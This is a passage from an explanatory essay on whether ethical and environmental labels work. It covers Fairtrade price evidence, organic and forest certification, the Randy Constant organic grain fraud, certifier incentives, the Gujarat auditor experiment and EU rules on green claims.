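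Buyers kept to the price rules almost exactly. In the slump of 2001 to 2003 they paid about 60 cents a pound more for Fairtrade coffee, which roughly doubled the price. But the association could sell only a small part of its coffee as Fairtrade, so the gain averaged 10.4 cents a pound across all its certified coffee. The share sold as Fairtrade never exceeded 28% in any year and fell to 13% at the depth of the slump, when selling as Fairtrade was worth most. No seller would choose that pattern, but it is consistent with growing competition from other certified coffee.

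Over the 13 years, the gain averaged 4.4 cents per certified pound. Certification cost about 3 cents a pound, but producers paid for it only from 2004, so their net benefit over the whole period was 2.5 cents. From 2005 to 2009 they lost 1.2 cents a pound. The median grower would have gained about $53 a year if the cooperative passed on the full net benefit, and about $20 if it passed on the share of the price that growers usually received. The label also did little to steady prices. The standard deviation of the association's price, a measure of how much it varied, stayed at 32 cents, when it would have been 14 cents if all the coffee had sold on Fairtrade terms.

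The losses of 2005 to 2009 are weaker evidence than they look. The market price was high in those years, so producers were paying for price protection they did not need. The small long-run gain is better evidence, and it would have been even smaller, about 1.4 cents, if producers had paid for certification throughout. However, the study covers only one association and counts only prices, so it leaves out any benefit from credit, training or steadier relations with buyers.

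Much certified coffee is still not sold as certified. Fairtrade producers reported growing 525,547 tonnes in 2024, while traders reported buying 142,413 tonnes on Fairtrade terms, according to Fairtrade International's *Monitoring the scope and benefits of Fairtrade* (2026). That is about 27%, though the two totals come from different reporting systems. The share was about 36% for coffee that was also organic and 19% for the rest. For 2023, Fairtrade International reported that cooperatives sold an average of 35% of their coffee on Fairtrade terms, and said the figure had risen mainly because cooperatives with few Fairtrade sales had dropped their certification. This is the same mechanism in reverse, as cooperatives leave until certification pays for those that stay. Across all labels, Luna and Trottier-Michaud estimate that about 51% of certified coffee was sold as certified in 2023.

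At 27%, the 20-cent gain in the table shrinks to 5.4 cents per certified pound before certification costs. The 80-cent gain shrinks to about 22 cents, or less if sales fall in a slump as they did in Guatemala.

### Who gained in Costa Rica

The study by Dragusanu and colleagues is often read as the more favourable one, and it is more favourable on farmers' incomes. They followed all 329 coffee mills in Costa Rica from 1999 to 2014, and 24 of the mills held a Fairtrade certificate at some point. They compared each mill with itself in other years and allowed for changes that affected all mills at once.

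That still leaves a problem if a mill certifies just as its business is changing for other reasons, such as winning a large foreign contract. So the researchers looked at whether certified mills did better in years when the world price was further below the Fairtrade minimum, since managers who can choose when to certify still cannot control the world price.

For each extra cent by which the Fairtrade price exceeded the market price, certified mills got about 0.11 cents more for their exports. They would have got the whole cent if the label had worked perfectly. Taken literally, the estimate means that they sold only 11% of eligible coffee as Fairtrade. This is probably too low, because errors in measuring prices would bias the estimate towards zero, and the four cooperatives interviewed in 2012 reported selling 80%, 53%, 40% and 10%. Still, the estimate is not far from the Guatemalan result,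 where members kept about a sixth of a 60-cent gain. Certified mills were also about 5 percentage points less likely to close each year, a large difference given that only about 5% of mills closed in a typical year.

To estimate the effect on household incomes, the researchers used national surveys from 2001 to 2009 and measured the share of each district's coffee exports that came from certified mills. The table shows the estimated effect of raising that share from zero to the average of about 9%.

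| Group | Share of coffee workforce | Effect on income |
|---|---|---|
| Farm owners and other skilled growers | 33% | +2.2% |
| Pickers and other unskilled workers | 61% | no detectable gain |
| Traders, hauliers and other non-farm workers | 6% | −2.6% |

The traders and hauliers earned about 40% more than farm owners, so the label shifted some income from richer people to poorer ones. But about 90% of the farm owners' gain came from the minimum price. The estimated effect on pickers, the largest and poorest group, was slightly negative but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The researchers also did not find more children in school, although cooperatives commonly spent premium money on schools and scholarships.

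The 2.2% gain is an average over all the farm owners in a district, including many who sold nothing through a certified mill, so it may understate the gain for those who did. But the world price was below the minimum for nearly all of this period, and the label will probably bring farm owners less at the prices of late 2026.

Other studies also find little benefit for hired workers. Dragusanu and colleagues cite research in Oaxaca, Mexico, where Fairtrade farmers received a coffee price 130% higher than other farmers did but paid their workers wages only 7% higher. They also cite research at sites in Ethiopia and Uganda that found no wage gain. A systematic review of several labels and crops by Oya and colleagues (2017) found that certified farmers earned more from the certified crop, but it found no clear rise in total household income or workers' wages.

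Some reported gains are much larger. Fairtrade International cites a 2022 study in which Indian Fairtrade coffee farmers had 66% more net revenue than others, and a 2025 study from Ethiopia's Sidama region that found higher household incomes among farmers certified as both Fairtrade and organic. How much of these gaps can be credited to the label depends on how well the researchers accounted for differences between farmers who joined and those who didn't. Ignoring those differences can overstate or understate the label's effect. In Costa Rica, cooperatives often said producers turned to Fairtrade when they had trouble selling their coffee. If so, a simple comparison would make the label look worse than it is.

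The premium itself is easier to trace. Coffee cooperatives received 57.6 million euros in 2024, or about 85 euros for each Fairtrade coffee farmer. Fairtrade International reports that, across all crops, small farmers' organisations spent 35% of their premium on production, 32% on running the organisation and 16% on payments to members and their families. It notes that such figures show how producers chose to spend the money, not what the spending achieved.

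### Forests and organic fields

The evidence on forest certification varies with the place and with what researchers measure. Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter (2018) compared FSC-certified forests in Mexico with similar uncertified ones, before and after certification, and detected no effect on deforestation. Miteva, Loucks and Pattanayak (2015) used a similar approach for logging concessions in Indonesia and estimated that certification cut deforestation by about 5 percentage points between 2000 and 2008.

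Deforestation may be the wrong test for this label, because the FSC certifies forests that people intend to go on logging. Owners who plan to harvest timber again in thirty years have a reason not to clear the land even without a certificate, so certification may not prevent much clearing. It could still change how they log and whether they keep poachers out. Zwerts and colleagues (2024) set camera traps in 14 logging concessions in Gabon and the Republic of Congo and recorded more mammals in the FSC-certified ones, especially large species such as elephants and gorillas. They matched certified concessions with nearby uncertified ones but had no pictures from before certification, so some of the difference may have existed already.

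Organic farming does change what happens in the field, since most conventional farmers do use the fertilisers and pesticides it forbids. Whether that helps the environment depends on whether one counts by the hectare or by the tonne of food. Organic yields are lower, by about 25% on average in a widely cited analysis by Seufert, Ramankutty and Foley (2012). If an organic field causes 20% less pollution than a conventional one but yields 25% less food, its pollution per tonne is

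0.80 ÷ 0.75 = 1.07

or 7% more.

Tuomisto and colleagues (2012) found this kind of reversal when they pooled European studies. The typical organic farm leached 31% less nitrogen per hectare than a conventional one but 49% more per unit of product, and it needed 84% more land for the same output. These figures come from partly different sets of studies, so one can't be calculated exactly from another. Organic farms also used less energy per unit of product. Tuck and colleagues (2014) found about 30% more species on organic farms than on conventional ones.

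The figures per hectare matter most to someone who lives beside the farm and drinks from its well. A shopper who wants her household's food to do less damage overall needs the figures per unit of food, and also needs to know where the extra land comes from. If it comes from forest, the loss there could outweigh the gain in the field. Most people who buy organic food have probably never had to choose between these measures.

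### Why buyers cannot correct an ineffective label

The share of a buyer's money that reaches its intended purpose therefore varies widely, even when nobody cheats. At the market price of late November, a shop that charged an extra dollar for a pound of Fairtrade coffee would owe the cooperative only 20 cents of it, plus a little more because beans lose weight in roasting. The cooperative would then have to cover the cost of certifying the coffee it could not sell as Fairtrade. Some of the remainder would reach farm owners, but perhaps none would reach the pickers. Organic buyers more reliably get food that was farmed differently, but not necessarily with less pollution per meal.

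Shoppers can't see whether a farmer followed the rules, let alone whether the rules raised his income, so they don't know when to take their money elsewhere, as buyers in an ordinary market would. Inspectors can correctly report that every farmer complied even if incomes haven't risen, and journalists have no wrongdoing to expose. Dragusanu and colleagues needed 16 years of records from every mill in a country to produce an estimate, and it was still imprecise.

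The intended beneficiaries may not know whether certification helps them either, because they cannot observe what their lives would have been like without it. Dragusanu and colleagues describe interviews from 1999 with farmers in certified Costa Rican cooperatives. Most said their standard of living had risen since certification began ten years earlier, but none named Fairtrade as the reason. Fairtrade may not have been the reason, if coffee farmers everywhere were doing better, or it may have helped without their noticing.

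A scheme owner therefore gains few sales by making its standard more effective. If it limited new members so that existing ones could sell more of their coffee as Fairtrade, or required farm owners to share the gain with their pickers, the label would do more good. But shoppers would see the same logo on the bag and have no more reason to buy the coffee than before.

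## Fraud, and inspectors paid by those they inspect

Guatemala's coffee buyers kept to the Fairtrade price rules, and the label still did little for growers. In other markets, producers break the rules and use the label anyway. Someone who cares only about money will do this when

*G* > *p* × *L*

where *G* is the extra profit from the false claim, *p* is the chance of getting caught, and *L* is everything he loses if caught, including any of the profit he has to give back.

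For organic grain, *G* is large and *p* is small. Organic corn often sold for twice the price of conventional corn in the 2010s, according to Farming Portal's *The Great Organic-Food Fraud*, a repost of Ian Parker's 2021 New Yorker article. A $25,000 railcar of corn became worth $50,000 once the seller called it organic, and the kernels looked the same.

Suppose a cheat has a 2% chance of getting caught in a given year and would lose $1 million if caught. His expected loss is $20,000, less than the $25,000 he gains by relabeling one railcar. If he relabels 100 railcars a year, he gains $2.5 million, and at the same 2% chance, his loss if caught would have to exceed $125 million to make cheating unprofitable.

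Ordinary fines are far smaller than that. MPR News reported that in 2013 the USDA fined 19 farmers and food companies a total of $87,000 for misusing the organic label. That is about $4,600 each, so even a cheat who was certain to be fined would make a profit on his first railcar. Making cheats hand back their profit isn't enough either, because *L* then equals *G* and cheating pays whenever there is some chance of getting away with it. The threat of losing the certificate or going to prison is what makes *L* large. Many farmers would also be ashamed to cheat, even when cheating would be profitable.

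### Randy Constant's grain

Randy Constant, a seed salesman and farm manager from Missouri, ran the largest known organic fraud in the United States. According to *Field of Schemes Fraud Results in Over a Decade in Federal Prison* (2019), a release from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of Iowa, he sold more than 11.5 million bushels of grain from 2010 to 2017 for at least $142 million, and over 90% of it was falsely marketed as organic. In 2016 his sales equaled about 7% of the comparable organic corn grown in the country and 8% of the organic soybeans. Most of the grain went to feed chickens and cattle, so shoppers paid organic prices for meat that wasn't organic.

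Constant had certified organic fields in Nebraska and Missouri, and he told customers that his grain came from them. He later admitted that he had bought some of it from other growers, some came from certified fields sprayed with forbidden chemicals, and some was a mixture of organic and non-organic grain. His associate John Burton did some of the spraying, according to *Missouri Man Sentenced to Nearly Two Years in Prison for His Role* (2019), another release from the same office. Burton also sold his own non-organic crops to Constant for more than he could have got on the open market.

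All of this was easy to hide. An organic certificate covers land for a year and isn't used up as grain is sold. Some certificates didn't state the acreage. Inspectors usually came once a year, by appointment, and a former inspector told Parker that a visit of more than a couple of hours could feel like a provocation. At least once, a farmer working with Constant sprayed a field but left the edges alone, so that anyone passing would see weeds, as they might in an organic field.

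Dividing Constant's 2016 corn sales by his acreage would have exposed him, because the result was about 1,300 bushels an acre, roughly ten times any plausible yield. Years earlier, a grain trader and Constant's business partner had compared notes by phone and realised that the trader had been buying far more corn than the company's Missouri fields could grow. Both told their certifiers in 2007 that they were uneasy about him, apparently to little effect.

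Other warnings came from laboratory tests. Organic rules forbid genetically modified crops, and a quick test can detect them. In 2001 a grain company turned away truckloads of Constant's soybeans that failed the test. In 2007 a processor in Nevada lost $100,000 on a contaminated shipment. The state's organic certifier investigated without result and the USDA did nothing, according to The Organic & Non-GMO Report's *Major newspaper cites Organic & Non-GMO Report as first media outlet*. Another buyer's load tested as entirely genetically modified in 2012, and that buyer's certifier pressed federal officials about it for six years.

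In 2014 a rival trader complained too, after noticing that Constant was selling corn for $375 a ton when it was scarce and others were charging over $400. The National Organic Program replied that it had found no apparent violations. A criminal investigation still began that year, for reasons that are unclear. The program's head at the time remembered another complaint, about a failed genetic test in Pennsylvania, and Parker thinks this may have prompted it. Investigators watched Constant's associates switching grain, and agents searched his house in June 2017.

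If that account is right, he was caught partly because he was careless about which grain he bought. Some of that grain would have passed a genetic test. A Missouri farmer who supplied him from 2010 said that he used synthetic fertiliser and weedkiller on his corn, but that it was not genetically modified.

The Organic Trade Association, which represents the American industry, accuses Parker of neglecting the facts, though it accepts that this was the country's largest organic fraud. The sales figures come from prosecutors, but the account of the inspections and ignored complaints relies more on Parker's interviews, some with people who had reason to blame others.

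A judge sentenced Constant to 122 months in prison and four associates to between 3 and 24 months. Constant also agreed to forfeit $128 million. If the word "organic" doubled the price of his grain, his gain was about half of his fraudulent sales, or roughly $64 million, so he stood to lose about twice what he had gained, assuming he could pay. The forfeiture alone would deter only someone who thought he was more likely than not to get caught. The prison term adds a good deal to the loss if caught, *L*, but doesn't change the probability of being caught, *p*.

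In July 2014, MPR News reported that there was little evidence of widespread organic fraud, although the USDA was receiving about 200 complaints a year. By then, Constant had been falsely selling grain as organic for at least four years. Because so few people are in a position to prove fraud, a small number of proven cases is weak evidence that sellers are honest.

### Imports and the 2023 rule

Imported grain was even harder to check. In May 2017 Peter Whoriskey reported in The Washington Post that a ship had carried 36 million pounds of soybeans from Ukraine through Turkey to California. According to shipping records, the beans began the journey as ordinary soybeans, fumigated with a pesticide, and arrived labeled organic. The new label added about $4 million to their value. That September the USDA's inspector general reported that the department could not give reasonable assurance that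 anyone was reviewing organic documents at American ports.

USDA's main response was *National Organic Program (NOP); Strengthening Organic Enforcement* (2023), a rule that businesses had to follow from March 19, 2024. A summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, *USDA issues final rule strengthening oversight and enforcement of its organic regulations*, lists many of the changes. The table explains the main ones.

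| Control | How it works |
|---|---|
| Certification of brokers and traders | Most firms that buy and sell organic goods must keep records and admit inspectors, even if they never handle the goods |
| Import certificates | A certifier must vouch electronically for each organic shipment that enters the country |
| Traceability and quantity checks | Inspectors follow products back through the records and compare how much a business sold with how much it grew or bought |
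| Unannounced inspections | Certifiers must make surprise visits to at least 5% of their clients each year |
| Labels on bulk containers | Sacks and crates must identify their contents as organic and link them to the records, so that handlers don't mix or fumigate them by mistake |
| Standard certificates | Certifiers produce them from a federal database, where buyers can check that they are valid |
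| Fraud prevention plans | Each business must write down where fraud could enter its supply chain and how it will guard against it |
| Inspector qualifications | Certifiers must show that their staff have enough training and experience |
| Rules for producer groups | Small farmers who share one certificate must inspect each other's compliance through an internal system, which the certifier then checks |

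The quantity check is probably the most useful against a fraud like Constant's, because an inspector who compared his sales with his acreage would have seen that the yield was impossible. Brokers now also need certificates, which makes it harder to hide sales in a separate company, as he might have done with the brokerage he owned.

A quantity check is less help when the farmer grew the grain he sold, because his sales can match his acreage even if he broke the organic rules. Mark Haines, an Iowa farmer, pleaded guilty in April 2023 to mail fraud and conspiracy. His main violation of the organic rules was planting treated seed, which he hid from the state agency that certified him, according to *Sigourney Man Sentenced to Mail Fraud and Defrauding the IRS*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Iowa. He was sentenced to 33 months in prison.

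A rise in prosecutions could mean either more fraud or better detection, so counting them will not show whether the new rule works. The rule also leaves most of the checking to certifiers, whom producers still choose and pay.

### Why a certifier may go easy on a client

A farmer who thinks his certifier is too strict can hire another. Constant's former partner told Parker that he was drawn to their certifier, Quality Assurance International (QAI), partly because people thought it didn't nitpick. QAI says that its inspectors understand farming in their regions. When QAI suspended the business in 2015, Constant got a new certificate in his own name from another certifier, which says he never mentioned the suspension.

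The certifier faces a choice much like the farmer's. Going easy on a client pays when

*F* + *s* > *r* × *D*

where *F* is the future profit from a client who would otherwise leave, *s* is the money saved by inspecting less carefully, *r* is the chance that someone exposes the failure, and *D* is the damage to the certifier if that happens. If a client is worth $2,000 a year for ten years, a careful inspection would cost $5,000 more, and there is a 1% chance of a scandal that costs $1 million, then leniency brings in $25,000 against an expected loss of $10,000. Nobody has to take a bribe. The inspector just doesn't ask for the second box of receipts.

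In *The Reliability of Certification*, Jahn, Schramm and Spiller (2005) modelled the incentives of food certifiers and found tendencies towards price wars and considerable differences in how well certifiers did their work. They proposed four remedies. Making auditors less dependent on their clients reduces *F*. Greater legal liability raises *D*. So do stronger reputation effects, because a certifier who fails then loses other clients. Cheaper audits reduce *s*, for example if inspectors can concentrate on the riskiest farms. A price war has the opposite effect, since a certifier who has cut its fee has less money for a long visit.

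Even a certifier who never lies may tell buyers very little. Alessandro Lizzeri showed this in 1999 for a monopoly certifier in a market where each producer's quality is fixed and only the producer knows it. Suppose buyers value different coffees at anything from 9 to 12 a bag, spread evenly. The certifier passes all but the very worst and charges 1.50 a bag. Buyers assume that coffee without the seal is the worst and pay 9 for it. Coffee with the seal could be almost anything, so they pay the average, 10.50. After the fee, producers keep 9, the same as they would get without the seal, so every producer is just willing to buy it. The certifier collects 1.50 on practically every bag.

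The certifier would earn three quarters less if it published each coffee's exact value. Producers of poor coffee would not pay to have theirs published. Buyers would then expect coffee without the seal to be below average but not necessarily dreadful, so a producer would lose less money by going without it. The certifier's best fee would fall to 0.75, and only the better half of producers would pay it.

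*Opacity and Honest Certification* (2013) notes that the result holds even if bribes are possible, since nobody needs to bribe a certifier who passes everyone, but changes if quality isn't fixed and producers decide how much to invest in it. A seal that reveals nothing gives a roaster no reason to pay farmers properly. If no roaster does, buyers won't pay extra for the seal and the certifier has nothing to charge for. Farmers and roasters do make such choices, so a certifier has some reason to run a meaningful test, though not to tell buyers everything they would like to know.

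Lizzeri also found that competition can push certifiers to reveal everything, which is hard to reconcile with the price wars in the food trade. The difference may be that buyers in his model know what each certifier's seal means, so a stricter test can fetch a higher price. American organic certifiers all award the same USDA seal, with their own names in small print, so a farmer who picks the strictest one takes on more trouble for a product that looks the same to most shoppers.

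### Paying auditors differently in Gujarat

An experiment with factories in India shows how much these incentives matter. In the state of Gujarat, plants likely to pollute heavily must submit a yearly audit by a private firm, which the plant chooses and pays. The firm visits three times to measure wastewater and chimney emissions. As safeguards, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its licence. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000. It seems some auditors were not taking all the measurements.

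*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment, run with the state's pollution regulator, that changed this for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. In 2009 and 2010 the researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants and paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees an audit in the first year. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year pay depended on accuracy, with the most accurate half of auditors getting 52,500 rupees an audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

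Towards the end, the engineers also re-checked plants under the old system, whose auditors did not expect a re-check. The table shows the results for airborne particles. "Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the legal limit.

| Share of readings | Auditors | Re-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system, above the limit | 7% | 59% |
| Old system, just below the limit | 73% | 19% |
| New system, just below the limit | 39% | 14% |

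Auditors under the old system evidently made up numbers that would pass without looking too good. Across all pollutants, they falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution at the plants where the researchers paid them, so the improvement can't simply be due to more honest firms signing up.

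Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower, mainly because their waste water was cleaner. The fall came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This fits how the regulator punished offenders. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. The size of the average fall is somewhat uncertain, because a few extremely dirty plants under the old system contribute a lot to it. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations.

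The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they could not measure the effect of each one separately. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. The changes also reinforce one another. An auditor who was paid more but never re-checked could keep the extra money and report as before. If re-checks were the only change, he would still want the plant to hire him again. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the cost at $1,300 a plant and the benefits at $7,300. They warn that over a longer period the re-checkers might start colluding with the auditors.

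A scheme owner could assign inspectors to organic farms at random and pay them from a pool in the same way. Re-checking their work would be harder, because a second inspector can reread a farm's accounts but can't see what the farmer sprayed in May. An engineer who returns to a plant after ten days can sample the same outlet and will get a similar reading if the plant has changed nothing. Label owners also lack the Gujarat regulator's power to shut a plant down.

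### Which auditors find violations

Who pays seems to matter less when the producer does not control the audit. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all by one large auditing company. The audits checked whether factories followed their customers' codes of conduct on matters such as child labour, wages and fire safety. Comparing each factory with itself over time, they found that auditors reported 8% fewer violations (about 5.9 instead of 6.5) when the factory or its agent paid than when the customer did.

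That difference is real but small compared with Gujarat's. The customers, mostly well-known brands, nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so a factory that paid usually had little chance to choose a lenient auditor. This suggests that letting a factory choose its inspector does more harm than having the factory pay him. The comparison is loose because nobody re-checked these factories, so the true number of violations is unknown.

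The number of violations reported also depended on who did the audit. Teams reported 4% fewer if a member had audited the factory before, perhaps because people look for what they found last time, or because they get friendly with the managers. They reported about one more violation for every seven extra training courses their most highly trained member had taken. Mixed-gender teams reported about 7% more violations than all-male teams, and all-female teams about 6% more. Unannounced audits, which organic regulators are counting on, found only slightly more violations than announced ones, and the difference could be chance.

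### Whether reputation is enough

Certifiers reply that a certifier with thousands of clients would be foolish to risk its reputation for one of them, since a scandal could drive away the rest. In the formula, this makes *D* enormous. But *D* is multiplied by *r*, the chance that somebody exposes the failure, and for a credence attribute it is not obvious who would expose it.

Sometimes an event makes it obvious that a certificate was wrong. In 2012 auditors certified that a factory in Pakistan met SA8000, a respected standard for working conditions. Short and colleagues recount that weeks later a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped by locked exits and barred windows. No comparable event reveals that a chicken sold as organic was fed conventional corn.

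People in the grain trade are better placed than shoppers to notice fraud, but they also make money from the label. The trader who complained about Constant in 2014 had bought two railcars of his corn to find out who was selling it so cheaply, and then resold the corn as organic. A soybean processor in Iowa learned of the criminal investigation and kept dealing with Constant's sales agent for another year. The head of one grain company told Parker that people in the industry were afraid to talk about fraud because it might destroy the market they were trying to improve. When prosecutors announced the charges in 2018, the certifiers, food companies and shops that had helped sell the grain did not tell their customers.

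Reputation gives auditors some incentive to be accurate. Even in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more. But they also point out that an auditor could win business by becoming known as lenient, and the plants that hired auditors were the customers most likely to hear about it.

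## Greenwashing and the laws against it

Randy Constant broke a clear rule, and an inspector with the right records could have proved it. A firm that calls its detergent "kind to nature" runs much less risk, because nobody can say what would make the phrase untrue.

*Greenwashing* means using false, vague or selective claims to make a product or firm look better for the environment than it is. Selling sprayed corn as organic fits this definition, but it is more useful to call it fraud, because "organic" has a definite meaning and better inspection can catch the cheating. A label with a weak standard is not greenwashing if it is honest about that standard. For example, the owner of a timber label might require only that foresters replant what they cut, and publish and enforce that rule. The label may do little for wildlife, but it does not mislead buyers. A shop would mislead them if it printed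 "saves the rainforest" beside the logo.

Lyon and Maxwell (2011), in *Greenwash*, define greenwashing more narrowly, as publishing good news about a firm's environmental or social record while withholding the bad. Under this definition, a firm can greenwash even if every statement it makes is true. One of their examples is the cruise line Royal Caribbean, which pointed to its advanced wastewater treatment when only 3 of its 26 ships had it. Those ships sailed in Alaska, where the law was strictest.

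### Four claims

A maker might print "eco-friendly" on a detergent bottle without ever having looked into the detergent's effects. If the detergent happened to be gentler than its rivals, the label would not make it look better than it is, but neither the maker nor the buyer would know that. It still makes sense to count the claim as greenwashing, because the maker is presenting a guess as knowledge.

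"Climate neutral" is harder to judge, because whether it is greenwashing depends on the project behind the claim and on what buyers take the words to mean. Suppose making the bottle releases a kilogram of carbon dioxide, and the maker buys an *offset* by paying a forestry project to absorb a kilogram elsewhere. If the trees would have grown without the money, the offset is not additional and the claim is false. If the project is sound, the atmosphere ends up no worse off, and a buyer who understands the arrangement gets what she paid for, but a buyer who thinks the factory has stopped emitting does not.

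The label "CFC-free" on a spray can is true but misleading. Governments banned these ozone-destroying gases from ordinary spray cans decades ago, but the label suggests that other cans still contain them. This makes the product look better than its rivals, even though they are CFC-free too.

Finally, the maker's marketing department might draw a leaf in a green circle and add the words "Planet Approved". Even if the detergent is as good as the logo suggests, the logo exaggerates the evidence, since many buyers will assume that somebody outside the firm has checked. Strictly, such a case falls outside the definition, but it misleads the buyer in much the same way, because with a credence attribute she has only the evidence to go on.

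### How a threat can make firms go quiet

In Lyon and Maxwell's model of selective reporting, a firm runs two projects, and each turns out either clean or dirty. Investors know how often the firm's projects turn out clean, but not how these two turned out. The manager may or may not have learned each result by the time he reports. He can publish or withhold what he knows, but he can't lie, because outsiders can verify anything he publishes. He wants to keep the firm's market value as high as possible.

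If he knows that both projects are clean, he reports both, and if he knows that both are dirty, he says nothing. If he knows that one is clean and the other dirty, he can report both, report only the clean one or stay silent. Reporting only the clean one is greenwashing. It works because investors can't tell whether he is hiding a bad result on the other project or hasn't learned the result yet.

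Activists investigate firms that report one success and nothing else. With probability α they discover a hidden failure and punish the firm, perhaps with a boycott, at a cost to it of *P*. The expected penalty for greenwashing is therefore

α × *P*

The activists punish firms for hiding a failure, not for having a dirty project, so a firm that says nothing is safe.

In the invented example below, a clean project is worth 100 to the firm and a dirty one is worth nothing. Each manager has a 50% chance of knowing how each project turned out. The cleaner firm's projects succeed 90% of the time and the dirtier firm's 30%. The table shows what each firm is worth to investors, minus any expected penalty, when its manager knows that one project succeeded and the other failed.

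| Manager reports | Cleaner firm, no penalty | Cleaner firm, expected penalty of 40 | Dirtier firm, no penalty | Dirtier firm, expected penalty of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both results | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Only the success | 182 | 150 | 118 | 90 |
| Nothing | 164 | 155 | 35 | 35 |

With no penalty, both firms report only the success. With the penalty, the dirtier firm does best by reporting everything. Investors expected little of it, so a proven success is worth having even with a failure attached. The cleaner firm does best by saying nothing, because investors assume that most of its projects succeed and give it the benefit of the doubt. (The value of reporting only the success falls by less than 40 because investors adjust. Once firms stop greenwashing, investors take a lone success at face value.)

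In the model, a higher expected penalty always reduces greenwashing, but it also pushes firms that are usually clean and know little about their own results towards saying nothing. Firms that are usually dirty and well informed move towards full disclosure.

The model treats the success rates of 90% and 30% as fixed, so it can't show whether the threat makes firms behave better. It shows only that the public can end up knowing less when greenwashing declines. One remedy is to make ignorance a less plausible excuse for silence. If the cleaner firm had a 95% chance of knowing each result, investors would read silence as a bad sign, and an expected penalty of 100 would make the firm report everything. Lyon and Maxwell therefore see a case for governments to encourage environmental management systems, which firms use to track their own impacts.

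Some evidence supports the part about dirtier firms. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled 11 million gallons of oil in 1989, major oil companies on average doubled the space their annual reports gave to the environment, according to research that Lyon and Maxwell cite. The evidence for silence, now called *greenhushing*, is thinner. They also cite interviews from 2005 in which many managers reported little or no effort to promote their firms' social programmes, and worried that promotion would look self-serving. We can't tell from interviews how much firms would have said if nobody had threatened them, but such managers may have had reason to worry. At the 2002 Earth Summit in Johannesburg, activists gave BP a mock award for greenwashing, while Exxon, which loudly doubted climate change, attracted less of their attention.

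Shoppers are also easier to fool than the investors in the model, who know how often firms hide bad news and discount their reports accordingly. Few shoppers do this when buying household products such as detergent. Because managers in the model can't lie, it fits selective truths like Royal Caribbean's better than baseless claims that a product is "eco-friendly".

### How the Commission reached its figures

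The European Commission's web page *Green claims* gives the best-known figure, that 53% of green claims are vague, misleading or unfounded. It comes from a consultants' study, *Environmental claims in the EU* (McGuinn, McNeill and colleagues, 2020), which first took a random sample of 1,305 products and services in web shops and 1,616 advertisements, across 15 countries. Assessors judged whether each environmental claim was clear, unambiguous, accurate and verifiable. They found explicit claims, in words or a logo, in 35% of cases, and at least one potentially misleading claim in 23%.

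National legal experts then spent about a day on each of 150 claims and judged 80 of them misleading, which is the 53.3%. The researchers gave priority to claims that the first assessors had already found misleading and preferred claims with no official scheme behind them, so the 150 were not a random sample. They wanted to understand the different ways claims mislead, and said they were not trying to draw statistical conclusions about particular countries or products.

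A claim also counted as misleading if it failed any one of three tests. The experts found 54 claims unclear, 47 inaccurate and 61 without enough evidence, and 31 failed all three tests. But 12 of the 80 were accurate and well supported, and failed only for unclear wording. The claim that milk was "naturally from Ireland", for instance, was unclear, although further research showed that the milk was organic. Different experts sometimes reached opposite verdicts on very similar claims.

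So the 53% figure is weak evidence about green claims in general. The random sample is better evidence of how common the problem is. In that sample, 35% of pages and advertisements had an explicit claim and 23% had a potentially misleading one, so about two thirds of those with a claim had at least one doubtful one. The share of individual claims that were doubtful could be different, because many pages had several. The assessors were also giving quick personal impressions. They found a potentially misleading logo in about a third of the cases with any logo, but potentially misleading text in about 70% of those with any text.

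The European Commission's *Green Claims Directive* (2023), a proposed law, presented a second exercise as confirmation. In November 2020 consumer authorities examined 344 online sustainability claims that had looked dubious in a broader screening. In 57.5% of cases the trader had not given enough information to judge whether the claim was accurate. Because of how the claims were selected, the results can't be applied to claims in general either, although The Brussels Times reported that almost half of all environmental claims by online traders were exaggerated, false or deceptive.

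The Commission also cites an assessment of 232 environmental labels in use in the EU, which found that verification was weak or absent for almost half of them. Other publications state this finding more strongly. The European Commission's factsheet *Circular economy* says that half of all green labels have no verification, although the assessment's figure included labels with weak verification. *Searching for Ecolabels* (2025), from the EEB, a federation of environmental groups, says that half lack *independent* verification. The assessment also counted labels rather than sales, giving an obscure logo on a few soaps the same weight as the EU's organic leaf, so it doesn't show how often shoppers encounter poorly checked labels.

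The measured rate of greenwashing also depends heavily on how strict the test is. In 2009, TerraChoice, an environmental marketing firm, found fault with 98% of 2,219 products that made green claims. One fault it looked for was promoting a single green feature, such as recycled paper, without attention to other important impacts. This is hard to avoid because few packets have room for a full account of a product's impacts.

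### What the EU now bans

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/825* (2024), on empowering consumers for the green transition, adds several kinds of green claim to a list of practices that are unfair in all circumstances. EU countries have had to apply it since 27 September 2026. An authority does not have to show that a listed practice was likely to sway a buyer's decision.

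Sellers may no longer make generic claims such as "eco-friendly", "green" or "biodegradable" unless they can prove "recognised excellent environmental performance". They can prove this by meeting the criteria of the EU Ecolabel or an officially recognised national equivalent, or by reaching the top class under another EU law. The proof has to match the claim, so the maker of a fridge in the top energy class can call it energy efficient, but not biodegradable. "Sustainable" is harder to justify because it also suggests good social conditions, which no environmental test can establish.

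A seller can avoid this ban by being specific. "Climate-friendly packaging" is generic, but a firm may state on the packet that all the energy used to make the packaging came from renewable sources, if that is true.

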